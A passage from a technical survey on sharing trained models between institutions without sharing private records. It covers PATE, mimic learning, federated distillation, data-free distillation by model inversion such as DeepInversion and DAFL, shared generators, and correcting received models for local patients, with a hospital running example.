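PATE needs many teachers, because the noise must be large compared with one vote but small compared with the majority's lead. Ten hospitals with one teacher each cannot meet both conditions. If they vote 9 to 1, the lead is 8, and noise with an average size of 20 makes the wrong class win 40% of the time. Each hospital could instead divide its records among 25 teachers. With 4,000 records per hospital, each teacher would have 160, slightly more than in the diabetes test. But a patient with records at two hospitals could then change two votes, which weakens the guarantee for that patient.

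The hospitals also need an aggregator that they trust, because it sees the votes before adding noise. This was not a problem in the original method, where one organisation held all the records. *CaPC Learning* (2021) uses encryption to adapt PATE to separate hospitals. In the protocol, as described in *Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning* (2022), a hospital encrypts an input and sends it to the others, whose models return encrypted labels. The protocol splits each vote into two shares, neither of which reveals the vote by itself. A "privacy guardian" then takes part in a joint computation that adds the noise and returns only the winning label. The hospitals must trust the guardian to follow the protocol, but they need not trust it with their votes or models. Because nobody else can read the input, a hospital can submit its own patients' data and does not need public data.

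The teachers' weights have to stay private. Papernot and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the guarantees "do not hold when an adversary has access to the model parameters" of the teachers. Each teacher learns from its records without any noise and may memorise some of them. An ordinary model that a hospital trains on its records is equivalent to one of these teachers. If the hospital sends the weights to another hospital, the recipient gets answers without noise, and PATE does not protect the patients. To share weights under PATE, the hospital would have to divide its records among many teachers of its own, train a student through the noisy vote, and send the student.

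### Mimic learning: one teacher and no noise

Researchers in other fields soon adopted the idea of sharing a student, usually calling it mimic learning, but often left out the parts of PATE that produce its guarantee. In *Share your Model instead of your Data*, Dehghani, Kamps and colleagues (2017) applied it to search engines, whose query logs are too sensitive to publish. They recognised that sharing a trained model does not guarantee privacy, so they also tried PATE's noisy aggregation, but with only three teachers. With the noise in the worked example above, even a unanimous vote of three would be wrong 46% of the time. Their student's score on a standard measure of ranking quality fell only from 0.234 to 0.226 when they added noise, which suggests that they added very little. They reported no ε and left formal privacy statements to future work, yet concluded that their approach guaranteed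 users' privacy.

Shafee, Baza and colleagues (2019), in *Mimic Learning to Generate a Shareable Network Intrusion Detection Model*, dropped both the ensemble and the noise. In their method, a security company trains one teacher on its private records of network attacks, uses it to label public traffic data, and shares a student trained on those labels. They argued that this protects privacy because the student never sees the private records. Their experiment used two sets of 57,900 records from the same collection, one as the private data and the other, with its labels deleted, as the "public" data. *On Sharing Models Instead of Data using Mimic learning* (2019) proposed the same approach for hospitals and tested it on three datasets of patients' diseases. In these tests, more accurate teachers produced more accurate students.

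A student can reveal information about records it has never seen, because it learns from labels that depend on them. Such labels can carry a lot of information, as they did for Hinton and colleagues' student that had never seen a 3. If a teacher has memorised something about one patient, its labels for similar inputs may carry traces of it. PATE limits these traces by letting each record influence only one vote and adding noise to the vote counts. With one teacher and exact labels, nothing limits them, and researchers later attacked distilled students to measure how much information about the records they leak.

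### Combining many models on shared inputs

Between 2019 and 2020, three influential schemes used distillation to combine models from many participants. They differ in what each participant sends out and where the shared inputs come from. None of them adds noise in its basic form.

| Scheme | What each participant sends | Inputs on which predictions are combined | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATE, for comparison | Votes, to a trusted aggregator | Unlabelled public data | One vote per input |
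| Guha and colleagues | A whole trained model | Unlabelled proxy data held by the server | One |
| FedMD | Class scores | A labelled public dataset | Repeated rounds |
| FedDF | Weights | Unlabelled data from another source, or generated images | Repeated rounds |

Guha, Talwalkar and Smith (2019), in *One-Shot Federated Learning*, had each device train a model to completion and send it to a server once. The server selected the most promising models and averaged their predictions. It could then distil this ensemble into a smaller model using proxy data. On three datasets, with 38 to 4,000 devices, the ensembles scored on average 51.5% higher than the devices' own models and about 90% as high as a model trained on everyone's data. Part of the gain came from devices with too few examples to train a useful model, where the ensemble was compared with a model that always gives the same answer.

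Guha and colleagues also wrote that distillation "enables privacy-preserving learning". Their models were support vector machines of a kind that stores some of its training records and compares new inputs with them, so a device that sends its model to the server also sends those records. The distilled model stores proxy inputs instead, which keeps the records from the other devices but not from the server. In the experiments, the proxy inputs were samples of the devices' own validation data, so a distilled model that stored them would have passed real users' data to everyone who received it. The researchers listed formal privacy guarantees as future work.

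*FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019) lets organisations, such as hospitals, learn from each other without sharing their models. It is designed for those that want to choose their own kind of model and keep its details secret. Each participant first trains its model on a large labelled public dataset and then on its own records. In each round after that, the participants compute class scores for the same 5,000 public inputs and send them to a server, which averages them. Each participant trains its model to match the average, then trains it on its own records again for a few passes.

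Ten participants, each with a different network, tested this on images. In one experiment, they had only three private images per class. In another, each had seen just one kind of animal or object from every broader category, so a participant whose only images of large carnivores showed wolves had to recognise lions as large carnivores too. Accuracy was on average 20% higher than when participants worked alone, and usually came within a few percentage points of what the same networks achieved when trained on everyone's private images. The participants had much to gain from each other because they had so little private data. Weak models also pulled the average down, and the method worked better when they were given less weight.

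Li and Wang presented the exchange of scores as collaboration "without data leakage". However, participants send new, exact scores in every round. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) showed that a server can use these scores to estimate a participant's mix of labels and to carry out membership inference.

FedMD also depends on finding a suitable labelled dataset. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) introduced FedDF, which needs only unlabelled inputs. Participants send their weights, as in federated averaging. The server averages the weights to get a starting model, then improves it by distillation, training it to match the average of the received models' scores on the unlabelled inputs. If the participants use several designs, the server keeps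 one student model for each design and trains them all to match the same average scores.

The extra step reduced the number of rounds needed to reach 75% accuracy from about 325 with federated averaging to about 39 with FedDF. This test used photographs in ten classes and 20 participants with very different mixes of classes, 40% of whom took part in each round. Photographs of other kinds of objects worked well as distillation inputs, as did images from a GAN trained before the exchange began. Even 1% of the available photographs gave reasonable results, but random noise made accuracy drop sharply. FedDF was also about six percentage points less accurate than the ensemble when the task had many more classes than the distillation images.

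Lin and colleagues claimed no more privacy than federated averaging provides. They acknowledged that models can memorise training data and that participants can leak this data by exchanging models, and they suggested adding differential privacy.

The models can have different classes. In *Model Composition*, Banitalebi-Dehkordi, Kang and Zhang (2021) merged networks that detect different objects, such as people and vehicles, into one that detects both. They ran the networks on unlabelled images, discarded uncertain predictions, and kept a detection if at least half of the networks able to recognise that object agreed on it. The 2018 version of PATE also discards inputs without a clear majority, but these researchers did so only to remove wrong labels. They claimed better privacy because owners need only let others query their models. Hiding the weights reduces what a recipient can inspect,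 but without noise or a limit on queries it provides no privacy guarantee.

### Proxy data in 2026

Suitable proxy data are easy to find for photographs, but often not for other kinds of records. In their 2026 review, Freire and colleagues cite legal obstacles and mismatched or missing data. Even a small shared collection may be impractical in a regulated field, and a collection that is legal in one country may break another's rules on where data can be stored.

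Most of the researchers in the review therefore made their own proxy data. Of the 51 studies, 39 used generated, synthetic or hybrid proxies, and only ten used a public dataset. The share of studies across the field that made their own is probably lower, because the review's search selected papers whose abstracts contained terms such as "synthetic data", "GAN" or "proxy". The median study had ten participants, which is far too few for PATE if each trains one teacher.

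There is little evidence on how proxy quality affects models. Forty-three studies claimed that better proxies lead to better models, but only 14 supported this with an experiment or a measured correlation. Only eight explicitly addressed proxies that differ from the private data, although hospitals with unusual patients are likely to face that problem.

No study released its synthetic proxy data in full, and two released them in part, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiments exactly or check whether the data resemble real records. Freire and colleagues argue that release should be uncontroversial, because the participants make these data in order to share them. This argument holds only if the data are safe to share, and the review also notes that most schemes do not protect a generator's output against membership inference.

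Seventeen studies (33%) analysed privacy explicitly, while the rest mentioned it only in general terms. About 30 relied on the argument that raw data never leave the participant. Four used differential privacy, but they did not consistently report δ or how the privacy loss added up over repeated releases.

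## Instances made from the weights alone, from 2017

A receiving institution may have no public data that resemble the source's records, and no suitable records of its own. If it has the teacher's weights, it can still make inputs by model inversion, which holds the weights fixed and adjusts an input until the model gives a chosen output, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights. The institution picks a target output such as "emergency return" and starts from random noise. It calculates how a small change in each input value would alter the probability of the target, shifts every value slightly in the direction that raises that probability, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

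Many inputs produce the target output, and most are useless. Suppose the model's probability of an emergency rises with age and creatinine. Inversion will keep raising both, and may end with a 300-year-old patient whom the model labels an emergency with near certainty. A classifier gives the probability of each label for an input, not the probability that such an input would occur. To get realistic instances, the receiver needs other evidence about the source's records.

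### Stored activations and class similarities

In *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, Lopes, Fenu and Starner (2017) had the source supply a summary of the network's activations, the values that its internal units take. The source makes this summary after training by running its records through the network. The receiver feeds noise into the network and adjusts it until the activations match the summary, then uses the adjusted inputs for distillation.

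The experiments compared several summaries on handwritten digits, with a student about half the teacher's size. The student classified 77.3% of test images correctly using means and covariances from the last layer alone, 85.6% using the same statistics from every layer, and 92.5% using a compressed copy of the activation patterns across each pair of neighbouring layers. Distillation on the real images gave 98.9%. Covariances become impractical in large networks because their number grows with the square of a layer's size.

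This approach requires the source to release the summaries as well as the model, so it cannot be applied to a model already published without them. Releasing the summaries also discloses more information computed from private records.

Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, removed the need for them. Their method uses the last layer of the teacher, which holds one list of weights, wᵢ, for each class. The network gives a class a high probability when the features it has computed line up with that class's list, so two classes with similar lists depend on similar features. The similarity of classes i and j is

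C(i, j) = wᵢ · wⱼ / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

The receiver then proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the similarities and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1.
2. For each class, it draws many soft labels from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Similar classes tend to get probability together. A scaling factor β controls the spread: a very small β puts almost all the probability on one class.
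3. For each soft label, it starts from noise and adjusts the input until the teacher's output matches.
4. It trains the student on these inputs at a temperature of 20.

In the hospital example, if "no return" and "planned visit" have similar weights, one target might be 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the next 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01. Students trained on such instances were consistently more accurate than students trained on instances whose targets each gave one class a probability of 1. The varied targets probably help because they place some instances near the teacher's decision boundary.

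The student reached 98.77% accuracy on digits, compared with 99.25% for distillation on real images. It reached 79.62% on pictures of clothing, compared with 89.66%, and 69.56% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, compared with 80.08%. The class similarities give some information about how the labels relate, but very little about what a realistic photograph contains.

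### DeepInversion

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, pointed out that most image networks already store statistics much like those that Lopes and colleagues asked the source to store, in their batch-normalisation layers. During training, each of these layers rescales every channel (the output of one filter) using its mean and variance over the current batch of inputs. Once in use, the network may have to process one image at a time, so the layer instead uses running averages of the means and variances from training. These averages are saved in the same file as the weights, so a source that sends such a network also sends a summary of how its records activated the network at many depths. *The Knowledge Within* (2019) also describes using these statistics to compress networks without their training data.

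The method, called DeepInversion, fills a batch of images with random noise and gives each image a target class y. It then repeatedly adjusts the pixels x̂ to reduce

L(x̂, y) + α_tv · R_TV(x̂) + α_ℓ₂ · R_ℓ₂(x̂) + α_f · R_feature(x̂)

The α values set the weight of each term:

- L is the cross-entropy between the teacher's output and the target class. It makes the teacher recognise the image as intended.
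- R_TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and R_ℓ₂ penalises extreme pixel values. Together these are the image priors, which express the assumption that photographs are mostly smooth.
- R_feature penalises any mismatch with the stored statistics.

The last term is

R_feature(x̂) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x̂) − mₗ‖₂ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(x̂) − vₗ‖₂

where μₗ and σ²ₗ are the means and variances that the synthetic batch produces at layer l, and mₗ and vₗ are the stored ones. Suppose a layer has a single channel with a stored mean of 0.8 and a stored variance of 0.25. A synthetic batch with mean 2.0 and variance 0.01 gets a penalty of 1.2 + 0.24 = 1.44. The very low variance means that the images in the batch are nearly alike in this respect, so the term encourages variety as well as realism. However, it constrains only the batch as a whole. Individual images can still be odd if their peculiarities average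 out.

An extended version, Adaptive DeepInversion, also searches for images that the student has not yet learned to classify. It adds a term, with its own weight, that rewards disagreement between the teacher's output p and the student's output q:

R_compete(x̂) = 1 − ½ · [KL(p ‖ M) + KL(q ‖ M)], where M = (p + q) / 2

The penalty is 1 if both models give two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and about 0.63 if the student gives 0.1 and 0.9 instead. Because L still penalises images that the teacher doesn't assign to the target class, the search moves towards images that the teacher classifies as intended and the student does not. The receiver makes new batches as the student improves and adds them to the earlier ones.

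Yin and colleagues tested the terms one by one on CIFAR-10. Each batch had 256 images and went through 2,000 adjustments, and every student started from random weights. VGG and ResNet are families of image networks, and the numbers are their depths in layers.

| Terms in use | VGG-11 to VGG-11 | VGG-11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class only (optimised noise) | 13.55% | 13.45% | 13.61% |
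| Image priors added | 36.59% | 39.67% | 29.98% |
| Feature statistics added | 84.16% | 83.82% | 91.43% |
| Disagreement added | 90.78% | 90.36% | 93.26% |
| The teacher itself | 92.34% | 92.34% | 95.42% |

Guessing would score 10%, so the students learned almost nothing from optimised noise, even though the teacher could classify such images as intended. The feature statistics made by far the largest difference.

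A further test suggests why. The researchers made images using a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested other networks on them. With image priors alone, ResNet-18 recognised 28.0% of the images and VGG-11 only 6.7%. Adding the feature statistics raised these figures to 94.4% and 80.1%. The statistics seem to steer the search away from patterns that only one network responds to and towards features shared by networks trained on real photographs.

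ImageNet was also the harder test of distillation. A student with the teacher's design, trained on 140,000 synthetic images, reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 77.26%. The training used 250 passes through the images and a technique that blends pairs of images. With 90 passes and no blending, the student reached 68.0%, while 127,000 real photographs from a different collection gave 72.3%, so a receiver with good proxy data would have done better to use it.

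These experiments also chose the weights of the terms by trying several values and keeping those that gave the most accurate student. A receiving hospital could do the same only if it had enough labelled records to measure accuracy.

Images generated by DeepInversion can also replace the random inputs used in pseudorehearsal, the 1995 technique for preserving what a network has learned. Yin and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it to recognise 200 bird species, mixing in 250 synthetic images for each old class. Average accuracy on the old and new classes was 67.6%, compared with 69.1% when they used real ImageNet images and 47.6% for an earlier method that used no old images. But when the old and new classes were similar, the synthetic images gave no advantage over that earlier method. A hospital that continues training a received model on its own patients may be closer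 to this case.

### Training a generator against the teacher

DeepInversion solves a new optimisation problem for every batch. Making 215,000 ImageNet-sized images took about 2,800 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), or 260 hours when the researchers began with smaller images and enlarged them partway through. The alternative is to train a generator once and then draw as many instances as needed.

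Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, introduced such a method, DAFL. A GAN's second network needs real images to learn from, so DAFL puts the unchanged teacher in its place. The generator turns noise into images, the teacher processes them, and training adjusts the generator to reduce a weighted sum of three terms:

- The one-hot term is the cross-entropy between the teacher's output and its own top class. It favours images that the teacher classifies confidently, whatever the class.
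- The activation term is lower when the features just before the teacher's last layer are larger. It rests on the observation that real images tend to activate a trained network more strongly than noise does.
- The balance term is lowest when the teacher's average output over a batch gives every class the same probability.

On handwritten digits, a student trained with all three terms reached 98.20% accuracy. Without the balance term, accuracy was 42.07%, because the generator produced very uneven numbers of each class. The one-hot term alone gave 78.77%, worse than the 88.01% from random images. The balance term suits test collections with the same number of images in each class. Hospital outcomes are rarely so even, so the term would make the generator produce far more emergencies than the source's records contained.

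DAFL's student reached 92.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.47% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.34% and 76.87% for distillation on the real images. Distillation on random noise gave 14.89% on CIFAR-10, so the 88.01% it gave on digits is a poor guide to harder tasks.

*Up to 100× Faster Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Mo and colleagues, 2021) combined the two approaches in a method called FastDFKD. For each batch of images, the method copies a generator, adjusts the copy for a few steps using the DeepInversion loss, and saves the resulting images. It then moves the original generator's weights slightly towards the copy's. The original generator gradually learns features that many images share, such as the texture of fur, so the method does not have to find them again for every batch.

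The researchers compared the methods using a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. The hours cover making the images on one GPU but exclude training the student.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | GPU-hours for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 93.26% | 61.32% | 42.1 |
| DAFL | 92.22% | 74.47% | 2.73 |
| FastDFKD, 5 steps per batch | 93.63% | 72.82% | 0.14 |
| FastDFKD, 10 steps per batch | 94.05% | 74.34% | about 0.28 |

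On ImageNet, FastDFKD took 6.28 hours and DeepInversion took 166. Their students were about equally accurate, at 68.61% and 68.00% respectively. A method that trained a separate generator for each of the 1,000 classes took about 300 hours, and its student reached 69.75%.

A single generator takes little compute, but may not produce enough variety. With a different, smaller pair of networks on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of DAFL's student fell to 20.88%, while DeepInversion's reached 53.77% and FastDFKD's 54.02%. A hospital with one teacher can manage even 42 GPU-hours, so reliability may matter more than speed. Speed matters more for schemes that train a generator against many institutions' models.

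Fang and colleagues also tried real proxy data on ImageNet, with a less encouraging result than Yin and colleagues had. A student distilled on 1.8 million photographs of places reached 55.74% accuracy, well below the result from synthetic images, probably because photographs of places contain fewer of the objects in ImageNet's classes.

### Networks without batch normalisation

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other, have replaced older designs in many uses. They rescale each input using its own values, so they store no running averages for R_feature to match.

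He, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Statistical Priors*, measured the effect on 100 of ImageNet's classes. Their own method is UniDFKD. NAYER, the strongest earlier method on average, guides its generator with numerical representations of the class names.

| Source of the student's images | ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, with stored statistics | Transformer to smaller transformer, without them |
|---|---|---|
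| DeepInversion | 55.98% | 3.60% |
| FastDFKD | 69.84% | 13.34% |
| NAYER | 78.60% | 39.30% |
| UniDFKD | 83.08% | 71.16% |
| Real images | 84.72% | 83.20% |

To find a replacement for the statistics, He and colleagues first examined why the statistics work. They matched the statistics of one part of a network at a time. Matching the early layers, which respond mostly to textures, hardly improved the student. Matching only the deepest part worked nearly as well as matching the whole network, and the statistics there differed clearly between classes. They concluded that the useful information was about what an image shows, and that other sources could supply it.

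UniDFKD uses a language model to write 200 descriptions of each class from its name alone. A text encoder turns these into lists of numbers that steer every layer of the generator. A further term is based on the assumption that the regions the teacher relies on are, on average, near the centre of the image, as objects in photographs usually are. The student learns to match both the teacher's probabilities and its map of these regions.

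The instances no longer come from the weights alone, because the language model and the text encoder bring in outside knowledge. This knowledge may not be essential, since in a test with transformers on CIFAR-10 the student reached 92.69% without the descriptions and 93.91% with them. The assumption about location can lower accuracy if it is wrong. Reversing it, so that the important regions were assumed to lie near the borders, reduced average accuracy over three pairs of networks from 94.29% to 90.67%. A tumour can be anywhere in a scan, so a hospital would need a different assumption.

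Heo and Choi (2025), in *Patch Rebirth*, aimed to speed up the inversion of transformers, using only the target class and a smoothness term. Making 128 images from a common transformer took about an hour on one GPU. At intervals, their method removes the patches to which the teacher gives most attention and saves them as a finished partial image. The remaining patches continue to change, and many become informative later, so one run yields several partial images, up to ten times faster. Their students did far better than the 3.60% in the table would suggest, probably because they had already been trained on ImageNet. They had to learn a new task from the synthetic images, but not how to process photographs. Shen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sparse Inversion and Token Relabel Enhanced One-shot Federated Learning with ViTs*, extend this kind of partial inversion to transformers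 from several institutions.

The source can also supply the missing statistics. In *InvCoSS* (2025), a method for medical images, the source runs its whole training set through the trained transformer once more, and the means and variances from its layers become the targets for inversion. Lopes and colleagues used the same arrangement, which requires the source to cooperate.

A few records may be enough to compute useful statistics. When Yin and colleagues replaced the stored statistics on CIFAR-10 with ones computed from 100 real images, Adaptive DeepInversion's student reached 90.52% accuracy, compared with 90.68% using the stored statistics. Ten images gave 89.99%, and one gave 84.28%. But statistics computed from a single medical image describe one patient's scan, so a hospital that wants to protect its patients should not compute them from just one.

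### Decision trees and tables

Inversion by small adjustments fails on decision trees. Suppose a tree tests only whether creatinine is above 1.5. Raising it from 1.2 to 1.3 doesn't change the output, so the calculation gives no direction for adjusting the value. Random forests and other ensembles of trees, which are among the most accurate models for tabular data, have the same problem.

A tree's structure reveals information about the training data more directly. Anyone who receives the tree can read its thresholds, and common file formats also record how many training records reached each leaf, the end of a branch. If 212 records reached a leaf for patients over 60 with creatinine above 1.5, the receiver can draw 212 synthetic rows within those limits. The receiver still has to guess where the values lie within the limits and what values the features not tested on that branch take. An ensemble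 of hundreds of trees gives many overlapping sets of limits but no count of the patients who satisfy several sets at once.

If a neural network for tables contains batch-normalisation layers, R_feature can be used as before. The image priors cannot be used, because they rely on neighbouring pixels usually having similar values, and there is no reason to expect this of neighbouring columns such as age and blood pressure. Categorical columns are also difficult, since inversion may set diabetes to 0.37, and rounding this to "no" can change the teacher's prediction. The recent methods for transformers are not easily applied to tables because they depend on image patches, or on objects being near the centre of a photograph.

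A hospital with its own patient data can use MUNGE, so inversion would be useful mainly for kinds of patients the hospital has never treated. But it is also least able to check whether generated instances of those patients are realistic.

### When the shared model is itself a generator

None of this is necessary if the source shares a generator trained on its own records. *Sharing Generative Models Instead of Private Data* (Szafranowska, Osuala et al., 2022) tested this on mammograms, using three public collections to stand for three hospitals. Two hospitals each provided a GAN trained on small image patches containing lesions. The third added 1,200 synthetic patches from these GANs to its own data to train a classifier to detect lesions. It needed no teacher to label the synthetic patches because the GANs produced only lesions.

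The clearest gain was for a transformer trained on half of the receiving hospital's data. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed lesions and false alarms, rose from 0.734 to 0.880 with patches from one of the GANs. But each score is an average of three runs, and the runs varied widely. A smaller, older network gained much less, and in the same setting its score fell slightly, from 0.661 to 0.652. The researchers wrote that synthetic patches improved the classifier in every experiment, but their tables contain several such falls.

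Part of the gain may come from extra healthy patches. To keep the classes balanced, the researchers added a healthy patch from the receiving hospital's own images for every synthetic lesion, but the classifier trained without synthetic patches did not get these additions. This matters most in the experiments on tumour masses, where the hospital started with only 70 real patches of each class.

Real patches from the other hospital often helped less than synthetic ones. For the transformer trained on half the data, the real patches lowered the score to 0.500. Szafranowska and colleagues suspect that differences in contrast and lesion size confused the classifier, and that the GAN reproduced these differences less strongly.

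One of the GANs began to produce the same few lesions repeatedly, a failure known as mode collapse. The researchers worked around it by saving the generator every 50 passes through the data and drawing patches from all the saved versions, which together gave more variety than the final one. A receiver that gets only the final version cannot do this, and cannot easily tell how many of the source's rarer lesions are missing. The researchers also warned that a shared generator could leak patient information. How realistic a synthetic instance looks does not show whether it is private.

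Language models are generative in the same sense. They give a text the probability

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = Πₜ P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where each w is a word or part of a word. To produce a text, the receiver runs the model on the words so far, draws the next word from the probabilities it returns, appends it and repeats. A hospital could train such a model on its discharge notes and share the weights. The receiving hospital would then ask for notes about patients who returned as emergencies, and train its own classifier on the results. A higher temperature gives more varied notes but also more implausible ones.

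The request also supplies a label, but the model may write a note that does not fit it. He and colleagues had a similar problem with their 200 descriptions per class. They grouped the descriptions by similarity and kept about half, those closest to the centre of each group. On CIFAR-10, in a version of the method without its location terms, this raised the student's accuracy from 89.09% to 89.77%. A receiving hospital that filtered notes this way would risk discarding notes on the unusual patients for whom it most needed another hospital's help. If it also has the source's classifier, it can instead keep all the notes and replace the requested labels with the classifier's soft labels.

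## Institutions with different patients and different recorded features, from 2017

Most experiments with distillation and synthetic instances take the teacher's and the student's data from the same collection. Real hospitals differ in the patients they treat and in what they record about them. The 2017 experiments by Chang and colleagues show how well models can be shared without these differences. After testing on retinal photographs, Chang and colleagues repeated the test on two other image collections, again dividing each among four simulated institutions.

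| How the institutions cooperated | Mammograms | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (average of four networks) | 55.7% | 32.0% |
| Averaged the outputs of their four networks | 61.1% | 38.6% |
| Single weight transfer | 61.1% | 37.9% |
| Cyclical weight transfer | 69.1% | 49.3% |
| Pooled all their images | 70.7% | 48.9% |

In single weight transfer, one network goes to each institution once and trains there until it stops improving. In cyclical weight transfer, the network goes around the institutions repeatedly, here moving on after each pass through an institution's images. As with the retinal photographs, only cyclical transfer came close to the accuracy of training on pooled images. Training for five to twenty passes before moving on lowered its accuracy by one or two percentage points.

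Sharing a model helped even when each institution had too little data to learn anything alone. Chang and colleagues divided 6,000 retinal patients among 20 institutions. A network trained on one institution's 300 patients was right 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing. When the institutions passed a network among all 20, its accuracy reached 78.7%, the same as training on the pooled data.

Every institution in these tests had the same number of patients and the same proportion of each class, and Chang and colleagues listed both as limitations. If hospitals have different patients, training at each hospital may make the network fit the local patients better and the previous hospital's patients worse.

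### Correcting a received model for local patients

Patients can differ between hospitals in two ways. One hospital may have more elderly patients, in which case a good model from elsewhere can still give the right risk for each person. Or patients with identical records may face different risks, perhaps because one hospital's region has better home care. A model from the other hospital then gives the wrong labels, and a student model trained on those labels learns the risks of the other hospital's patients.

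Gu, Lee and Duan (2022), in *COMMUTE*, proposed a method for the second case. It has three steps:

1. Each source institution trains a model on its own records and sends the model's parameters once.
2. The receiving institution uses its own labelled records to estimate a calibration term for each received model, which corrects for differences between the two populations. A penalty on the distance between populations limits the correction.
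3. The receiving institution generates synthetic data from the corrected models and uses them to train its final model.

Logistic regression adds up weighted features to get the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a received model of this kind gives a group of patients a 20% risk of returning, but 30% of such patients returned at the receiving hospital. The log-odds are −1.39 and −0.85, so a full correction would add 0.54. If the hospital has few records, part of that gap may be chance, and a penalty might reduce the correction to 0.40. The hospital would then label the synthetic patients in this group with a risk of 27%, instead of the 20% it would use if it ran MUNGE with the uncorrected model.

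Gu and colleagues tested how well COMMUTE predicts extreme obesity, using records from several sites in the eMERGE Network, which links medical records with genetic data. COMMUTE reached an AUC of about 0.80, while the other methods scored between 0.51 and 0.70. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In simulations, COMMUTE also protected against negative transfer, in which models from very different populations make the receiving institution's model worse.

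The idea builds on older work in statistics. The review *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) groups COMMUTE with methods that use a published model from another population to generate synthetic observations. It compares these methods to calibration estimators, which survey statisticians use to adjust a sample to known facts about a population.

### Choosing between models without local outcomes

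COMMUTE needs patients whose outcomes the receiving institution already knows. A new clinic may have none. Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *Synthetic Model Combination*, considered a receiver with several models and no outcomes, which knows only something about the patients behind each model. Published medical models often come with the means and variances of the patients' characteristics. The method uses them to estimate pⱼ(x), how common patients like x were in the training data of model j. It then averages the models' predictions with the weights

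wⱼ(x) = (pⱼ(x) + γ) / Σₖ (pₖ(x) + γ)

If two models were trained on patients with mean ages of 45 and 75, both with a standard deviation of 10 years, the model trained on older patients gets 86% of the weight for a patient aged 66. The tiny constant γ matters only for a patient unlike anyone in either group, for whom neither model is reliable. It keeps the slightly closer model from getting nearly all the weight.

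Chan and van der Schaar tested this on vancomycin, an antibiotic that doctors dose according to its predicted concentration in the blood. They combined six published models built on different groups of patients, including extremely obese patients, trauma patients and patients with sepsis. On simulated patients with four blood measurements each, the combination had an error of 12.8%, compared with 14.5% for the best single model. Without any measurements, its error was 41.8%, worse than two of the six models (32.7% and 35.8%), while the weakest model had an error of 83.3%. The weights depend on which patients a model learned from and not on how good it is, so a bad model can still get a large weight.

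The method also works poorly when there are many features, because no two patients are then much alike. In a test on handwritten digits with 784 pixels, no test image had a measurable density under any model's training data, so the researchers first had to compress each image to a few numbers. They also used sample images from each model's training data instead of means and variances, and three images per model raised the AUC from 0.50 to 0.83. A hospital that did this would share three patients' records along with each model.

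*Learnware and AI Model Management System* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a way to describe a model without including any real records. A "learnware" is a model together with this description, called a specification, which a central system uses to find suitable models for a new user. One part of the specification lists the model's inputs, units and label meanings. The other part, in the version for conventional models, is a small set of weighted synthetic prototypes. The developer runs the model on its training records and fits the prototypes to summarise both the inputs and the model's outputs. A user summarises a few of its own labelled cases in the same way, and the system looks for models with similar summaries.

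Zhou cites proofs that a prototype has zero probability of matching a real record. They also show that the extra information the prototypes disclose approaches zero as the number of records grows, as long as there are no more prototypes than the square root of the number of records. Under that limit, a hospital with 4,000 records could send 63 prototypes. But this second result applies to very large datasets, and it covers only what the prototypes disclose beyond the model, which may itself reveal information.

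Zhou also points out that statistical similarity does not help when models have incompatible inputs. Two hospitals with very similar patients, for example, may be unable to use each other's models because they record different features.

### When the receiving hospital lacks a feature

Consider a model that predicts emergency returns from age and creatinine, a laboratory value that rises when the kidneys work poorly. For 70-year-olds, it gives a risk of 0.10 if creatinine is normal and 0.60 if it is raised. The receiving hospital records age but not creatinine, so it cannot run the model on its patients. It needs a single label for a 70-year-old, which is an average over the possible creatinine values c:

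P(return | age) = Σ_c P(return | age, c) · P(c | age)

The model supplies the first factor. The second depends on the hospital's patients:

| | 70-year-olds with raised creatinine | Calculation | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hospital | 20% | 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Receiving hospital | 50% | 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 | 0.35 |

The weights are the same in both rows, so the receiving hospital cannot use them to tell which label applies. Some model files contain summaries of the training data, such as the number of records in each leaf of a decision tree, but these describe the source's patients. Generating more synthetic instances does not help either. The receiving hospital cannot look up its own figure of 50%, because it has never measured creatinine.

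The receiving hospital could measure creatinine in 100 of its 70-year-olds. Its estimate of the proportion with raised values would have a standard error of 0.05, and the model would turn this into an estimate of the proportion who return, with a standard error of 0.025. Recording whether 100 patients returned, without using the model, would give a standard error of 0.048. The model therefore about halves the error, if its two risks also hold at the receiving hospital.

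Even the correct label has limited use, because the hospital would assign a risk of 0.35 to all of these patients, when half have a risk of 0.60 and the other half 0.10. It can tell the two groups apart only if something else it records, such as a diagnosis of kidney disease, is related to creatinine.

The reverse mismatch causes a less obvious problem. If the source's model uses only age and the receiving hospital also records creatinine, the model still runs, but it gives every 70-year-old the label 0.20, whatever their creatinine level. A student trained only on these labels would learn that creatinine makes no difference.

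### Shared features and imputed values

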